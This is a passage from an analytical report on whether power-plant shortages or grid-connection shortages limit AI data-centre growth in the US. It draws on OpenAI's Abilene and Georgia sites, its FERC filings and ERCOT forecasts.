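The application requires a major permit, which involves the public comment and environmental review that the first ten turbines avoided. Governor Greg Abbott paused all data centre permits in September 2026, and the state had resumed reviewing them by mid-November (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, counted 38 on-site gas applications still pending and noted that Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor in January,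 has promised a longer pause. It is unclear whether Crusoe has its permit, and without one Microsoft could end up with buildings it cannot power.

### What the episode means for ERCOT

In six months, the plan for the next two buildings at Abilene changed from a 600-megawatt load for OpenAI to no load, and then to a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft with its own power plant. The buildings might now need almost no grid power in normal operation, but several hundred megawatts whenever the plant's turbines are out of service, if Crusoe arranges grid backup. A planner who correctly predicted that someone would build there could still have misjudged the grid power needed by the output of a large power plant.

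ERCOT and the Texas utilities have to plan before they know how much demand will materialise, because transmission lines and substations take years to build. ERCOT forecasts that peak demand will rise from 87 GW in the summer of 2025 to 200 GW by 2030, Argus reported. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, expects about 20 per cent of the headline numbers to materialise. If that applies to the 113 GW of growth, the 2030 peak would be around 110 GW. Building for 200 GW would then leave customers paying for unused equipment, but if the utilities build for 110 GW and Rhodes's estimate is too low, some data centres will have no connection. Rhodes's main worry was who would pay for the infrastructure if companies cancelled their expansions.

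OpenAI's move to other sites further complicates the count. If the 600 megawatts goes elsewhere in Texas, ERCOT's total stays the same, but the utilities must build in a different place. If it goes to another state, it drops out of the Texas forecast. Public figures are not much help. Argus described Abilene as having up to 5 GW under development, apparently by including capacity planned for other sites.

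### Abilene and the other Stargate sites

In April 2026 Epoch AI listed seven Stargate sites in the United States, and Abilene was the only one whose power sources included both on-site gas and the grid. The sites in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, were to rely on their own gas plants. The site in Milam County, Texas, would get most of its power from new generation built by its developer. The sites in Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio were expected to use the grid. Epoch AI attributes the choice of on-site gas to long waits for grid connections, and thinks this choice will save time but raise costs.

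Abilene cannot show how long those waits are, because its first substation was already there. It also cannot show how quickly a developer could build a gas plant in a state with less gas nearby or stricter permitting. The developers picked Abilene for its nearby gas fields and its wind and solar resources. Companies in a hurry build first where power is easiest to get, so the first site to open is likely to make the problem look easier than it will be at later sites.

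## Power plants or grid connections

The Abilene site had a substation before the data centre was built. At most other sites, developers have to wait for a grid connection, and the power plants needed to supply it may not exist yet. OpenAI has asked the US government for help with both problems, but its emphasis differs from document to document.

### Requests about the grid

Lehane's letter proposing 100 GW a year first discussed limits on how much electricity the country can generate, then turned to transmission. Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a transmission line in the Midwest, had taken 13 years to complete, and critical equipment often took more than two years to arrive. Lehane wanted federal loans and grants for new lines. He also wanted the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to improve how regions share the cost of lines between them, and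 Congress to expand FERC's power to approve lines that states are holding up.

Lehane wanted to speed up grid connections for both power plants and data centres. For plants, he proposed automatically enforcing the deadlines for connection studies and creating a fast track for simple projects such as batteries. For data centres, he proposed quicker connections for those that can cut their demand. Shortages of generation and of grid connections are hard to separate, because customers can't use a plant's power until it is connected.

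Lehane based his proposal on a Texas practice called "connect and manage". In much of the country, a new power plant may have to wait for upgrades to distant lines that its output could overload. ERCOT lets it connect once the equipment nearby is ready. If a line further away then approaches its limit, ERCOT orders plants to reduce their output until the flow is safe. The owner starts selling power sooner but accepts that some of it will go unsold. Lehane proposed a similar arrangement for large users such as data centres, which could connect before the transmission upgrades were finished if they agreed to cut their consumption whenever demand neared the grid's limits. This would make more use of existing lines and plants when they have spare capacity, but it wouldn't add any new ones.

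The idea has support in both parties. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) urged FERC to make transmission companies offer faster connections to large users that accept interruptible service. The Trump administration had already asked FERC to consider faster studies, possibly completed within 60 days, for users that agree to curtail their power use, according to FERC's guide to the proposal.

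### Different agencies, different emphasis

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting electricity users above 20 megawatts to the grid, which had previously been left to the states. In response, OpenAI asked for a "national interest" designation that would give loads above 250 megawatts a compulsory fast track, Latitude Media reported. It also wanted flexible users to connect before inflexible ones, and grid operators to study a data centre and a neighbouring power plant as one unit.

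Meta objected that many data centres can tolerate little downtime, and that regulators often restrict the use of backup generators outside emergencies. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, warned that a separate queue could cause more delay. Its independent market monitor called voluntary curtailment by data centres "regulatory fiction".

Utilities objected to studying a plant and a data centre together because, if a 500-megawatt plant fails beside a 500-megawatt data centre, the data centre suddenly needs all 500 megawatts from the grid. The objection is sound unless the data centre agrees to shut down with the plant.

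OpenAI (2025) filed a reply on 5 December 2025, signed by Keith Heyde, a director in its computing infrastructure team. Heyde wrote that the "speed, certainty, cost, and scalability" of grid connections would significantly shape where companies build data centres and chip factories. He repeated the forecast that the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy, and called large-load interconnections "now key to that convergence".

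OpenAI may see one problem with two parts, since new plants are useful only if the grid can connect them to users. Or it may tell each agency about the shortage that agency can address. That would explain the change in emphasis, because the White House can set a national target for capacity, while FERC oversees transmission and cannot order anyone to build a gas plant. The first explanation fits better because Heyde and Lehane each described both shortages. Heyde put China's 429 GW and the "electron gap" into a filing about connection rules, and Lehane spent much of a White House letter on FERC's business.

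Neither document shows whether the shortage of power plants or of power lines is worse, because OpenAI would want priority in the connection queue in either case. Priority would get it connected sooner if there are too few lines, and would get it a larger share of the electricity, at the expense of whoever connects later, if there are too few plants.

### FERC's response

On 18 June 2026, FERC gave six regional grid operators 60 days to justify their rules for large users or propose changes. It wanted faster studies, protection from rising costs for other customers, and new services for flexible users. It also wanted clearer terms for data centres that share a site with a power plant, and for plants built close to large users.

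FERC separately gave each operator 30 days to explain how it would secure enough generation. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, cites a forecast that data centres would account for 30 GW of the 32 GW growth in the region's peak demand between 2024 and 2030.

OpenAI got less than it asked for. The orders created no national fast track, and according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, they changed no rules by themselves and applied only in the six operators' regions. They therefore did not cover Abilene, which is on ERCOT's grid, or OpenAI's planned campus in Georgia. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, already offers a service close to what Lehane wanted. According to Foley, large users there can take interruptible service for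 up to seven years.

FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large users that lacked matching new generation, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The rejected plan suggests that PJM is short of generation, because an operator short only of wires would have little reason to ask data centres to bring power plants.

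### The Georgia agreement

OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, needs 3,200 megawatts, roughly the output of three reactors at Georgia's Vogtle nuclear plant. It would be the state's largest electricity user, according to *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026). OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the infrastructure and electricity service, and agreed to cut demand by up to 1,000 megawatts when the grid is under strain.

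The contract with the utility, Georgia Power, is secret. Staff at the state's Public Service Commission were preparing to object to it, but they approved it on 26 August 2026 after the utility accepted new conditions. Georgia Power promised not to recover lost revenue from other customers if OpenAI, or any other data centre operator, ends its contract early. It must also tell the commission within 15 days if a large data centre cancels its service (Kann and Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*).

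The utility also pledged $15 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household bill from 2029. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI described this as an estimated benefit of at least $15 a month. But Kann and Swartz explain that bills could still rise, because the utility promised only that base rates would be $15 lower than they otherwise would have been. Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch, a consumer group, said the benefits were based on "theoretical assumptions".

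Other critics objected that the elected commissioners never voted on the contract. Maggie Shober, of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, asked how Georgia Power calculates the cost of serving data centres, and what would happen if this one needed less power than expected and the utility could not find another buyer (Winckler, in *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*). The promise about early termination does not clearly cover a customer that stays but uses less power. A minimum bill could cover that case, but outsiders cannot check its size while the contract is secret.

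The agreement does little to show which shortage is worse, because Georgia Power supplies both the electricity and the connection. The utility is expanding the grid, at a cost that some estimates put at tens of billions of dollars. It has also proposed expanding Plant McIntosh, in the same county as the campus, possibly with two combined-cycle gas units (Effingham Herald's *Friday Public Hearing to Address Data Center Power Plant Expansion*).

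### What fifty hours of cuts would achieve

In the Grid Protectors Program of November 2026, OpenAI promised to seek similar arrangements for its future campuses. A campus that draws a constant 3 GW uses 26,280 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. If it cut its draw by 1 GW during the 50 hours when the grid is under most strain, it would use 50 GWh less, about 0.2 per cent of its annual energy, and would add 2 GW to the grid's peak instead of 3.

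When large users cut their demand at peak times, they ease both shortages, because the grid needs enough plants and transmission to meet its peak. A policy brief from Duke University's Nicholas Institute argues that this flexibility could let utilities postpone transmission upgrades and buy less generating capacity, if FERC writes its rules to allow it.

The bargain also looks cheap for the data centre. Stargate's equipment costs $10 billion per gigawatt each year, so leaving one gigawatt idle for 50 hours would waste about $57 million. Turbines to cover that gigawatt would cost roughly $1.4 billion at the same price per gigawatt as Abilene's gas plant. If agreeing to the cuts let the whole campus open one day earlier, that day would be worth $82 million on the same basis, more than a year of cuts would cost.

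Data centre companies used to resist such arrangements. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that about a year earlier another large company was still defending "five nines", the requirement that a data centre be available 99.999 per cent of the time. That allows about five minutes of downtime a year. McCarrick didn't think anyone was defending it now.

The example depends on the grid having a short, sharp peak. Demand in the 51st-busiest hour must be at least 1 GW below the maximum, or that hour becomes the new peak and the saving shrinks. Each additional flexible campus adds to the hours when some campus must cut its use. In a two-week shortage of 1 GW, the campus would have to cut 336 gigawatt-hours, nearly seven times its yearly allowance.

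Flexibility also fails where local lines have too little spare capacity. If the lines into the area could carry only another 1.5 GW, the campus would exceed the limit even after making its full cut. It would have to run at half power all year or wait for new lines. OpenAI acknowledged that flexibility cannot replace investment in new supply and transmission, Newsroom America reported. OpenAI has yet to settle how much its other campuses will cut, how quickly and for how long.

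### Evidence from outside OpenAI

A shortage of power plants should leave different traces from a shortage of connections.

| What to look at | If power plants are the limit | If connections are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity at the regional peak | Too little | Enough, but some users cannot reach it |
| Payments to plants for being available | High across the region | High mainly behind crowded lines |
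| New plants ready to build | Few | Many, held up in the queue |
| Sites with a strong grid connection | Still short of electricity | Open first |

The case that grid connections are the limit starts with unused generating capacity. If America's power plants ran at full output all year, they would produce about 11,000 terawatt-hours, and the country uses only about 38 per cent of that. Some of the rest is unavailable, such as solar power at night, but many gas plants are idle for much of the year because their power isn't needed. If the power lines had room, a user that could avoid the busiest hours could draw on these plants without waiting for a new one.

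The median wait to connect a new power plant to the grid also rose, from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. These figures cover generators, though, and give little direct evidence of how long data centres wait. Some of the delay comes from developers' own trouble with permits and finance.

The best evidence for a shortage of power plants comes from PJM, which holds auctions to set what it pays plants to be available at peak demand. The price was about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024. In the December 2025 auction, for the year beginning in June 2027, it reached the cap of about $333 across the region. PJM still fell about 6.6 GW short of its reliability requirement, leaving it with a reserve margin (spare capacity above expected peak demand) of about 15 per cent against a target of 20.

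Connecting data centres faster would worsen PJM's shortage of generation by adding demand, unless the data centres were flexible. Connecting power plants faster would ease the shortage, so it is partly a connection problem. The shortage also depends on demand forecasts, which include data centres that may never open.

The turbine backlog keeps developers from quickly filling such a gap with gas power, even where land, fuel and a grid connection are available. Latitude Media reported in 2025 that turbines were also getting more expensive.

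### The turn to on-site gas

Many developers have responded by building gas plants beside their data centres. An on-site plant adds generation and avoids the queue for a grid connection. A plant feeding the public grid would also add generation, and it would need fewer turbines because an isolated site must have spares. Companies that accept the extra cost of spares are therefore paying mainly to avoid the wait for a connection.

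OpenAI seems to consider isolation from the grid less than ideal. Lehane wrote that where the company builds behind-the-meter power (generation on the user's own site), it is pushing to connect to the grid so that surplus electricity can go to local communities. Bisnow, a property news outlet, reported that OpenAI offered in its "Stargate Community" plans to pay for grid improvements and new generation or to develop off-grid supplies.

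On-site plants can also be delayed. During Texas's 2026 pause on data centre permits, projects that had avoided the wait for a grid connection could still be held up waiting for an environmental permit. Such a rule can stop a project even where turbines and gas are available, so the delay would not be evidence of a generation shortage or a full grid.

### Different limits at different stages

OpenAI's largest announced campus, in Pike County, Ohio, shows how the limit can change as a site grows. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW of computing capacity there from SB Energy, which will build the campus in stages through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). The companies expect the first 0.8 GW in 2028, largely using the local utility's existing infrastructure. The rest will require new grid-connected power plants and new transmission lines. SB Energy has promised to pay for the lines and grid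 upgrades.

OpenAI found spare grid capacity for the first tenth of the campus. The rest would need both a faster connection queue and a new gas plant. The project is the clearest support for treating the shortages of connections and power plants as one problem, because OpenAI has contracted for it and outsiders can check its schedule. It also suggests that connections matter most over the next year or two, while companies are still finding spare capacity, and that power plants will matter more as they use it up. In PJM, the grid region that includes Pike County, power plants may already matter more.

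In November 2026 the International Energy Agency listed grid delays alongside shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on data centre growth. Power equipment shortages can affect both the generation of electricity, which uses turbines, and its delivery, which uses transformers, but packaging and memory shortages are separate from both. Pike County will use only Nvidia's computing equipment, so a shortage of Nvidia's chips, or of the memory they depend on, could leave buildings empty there even after the power plants and lines are finished.
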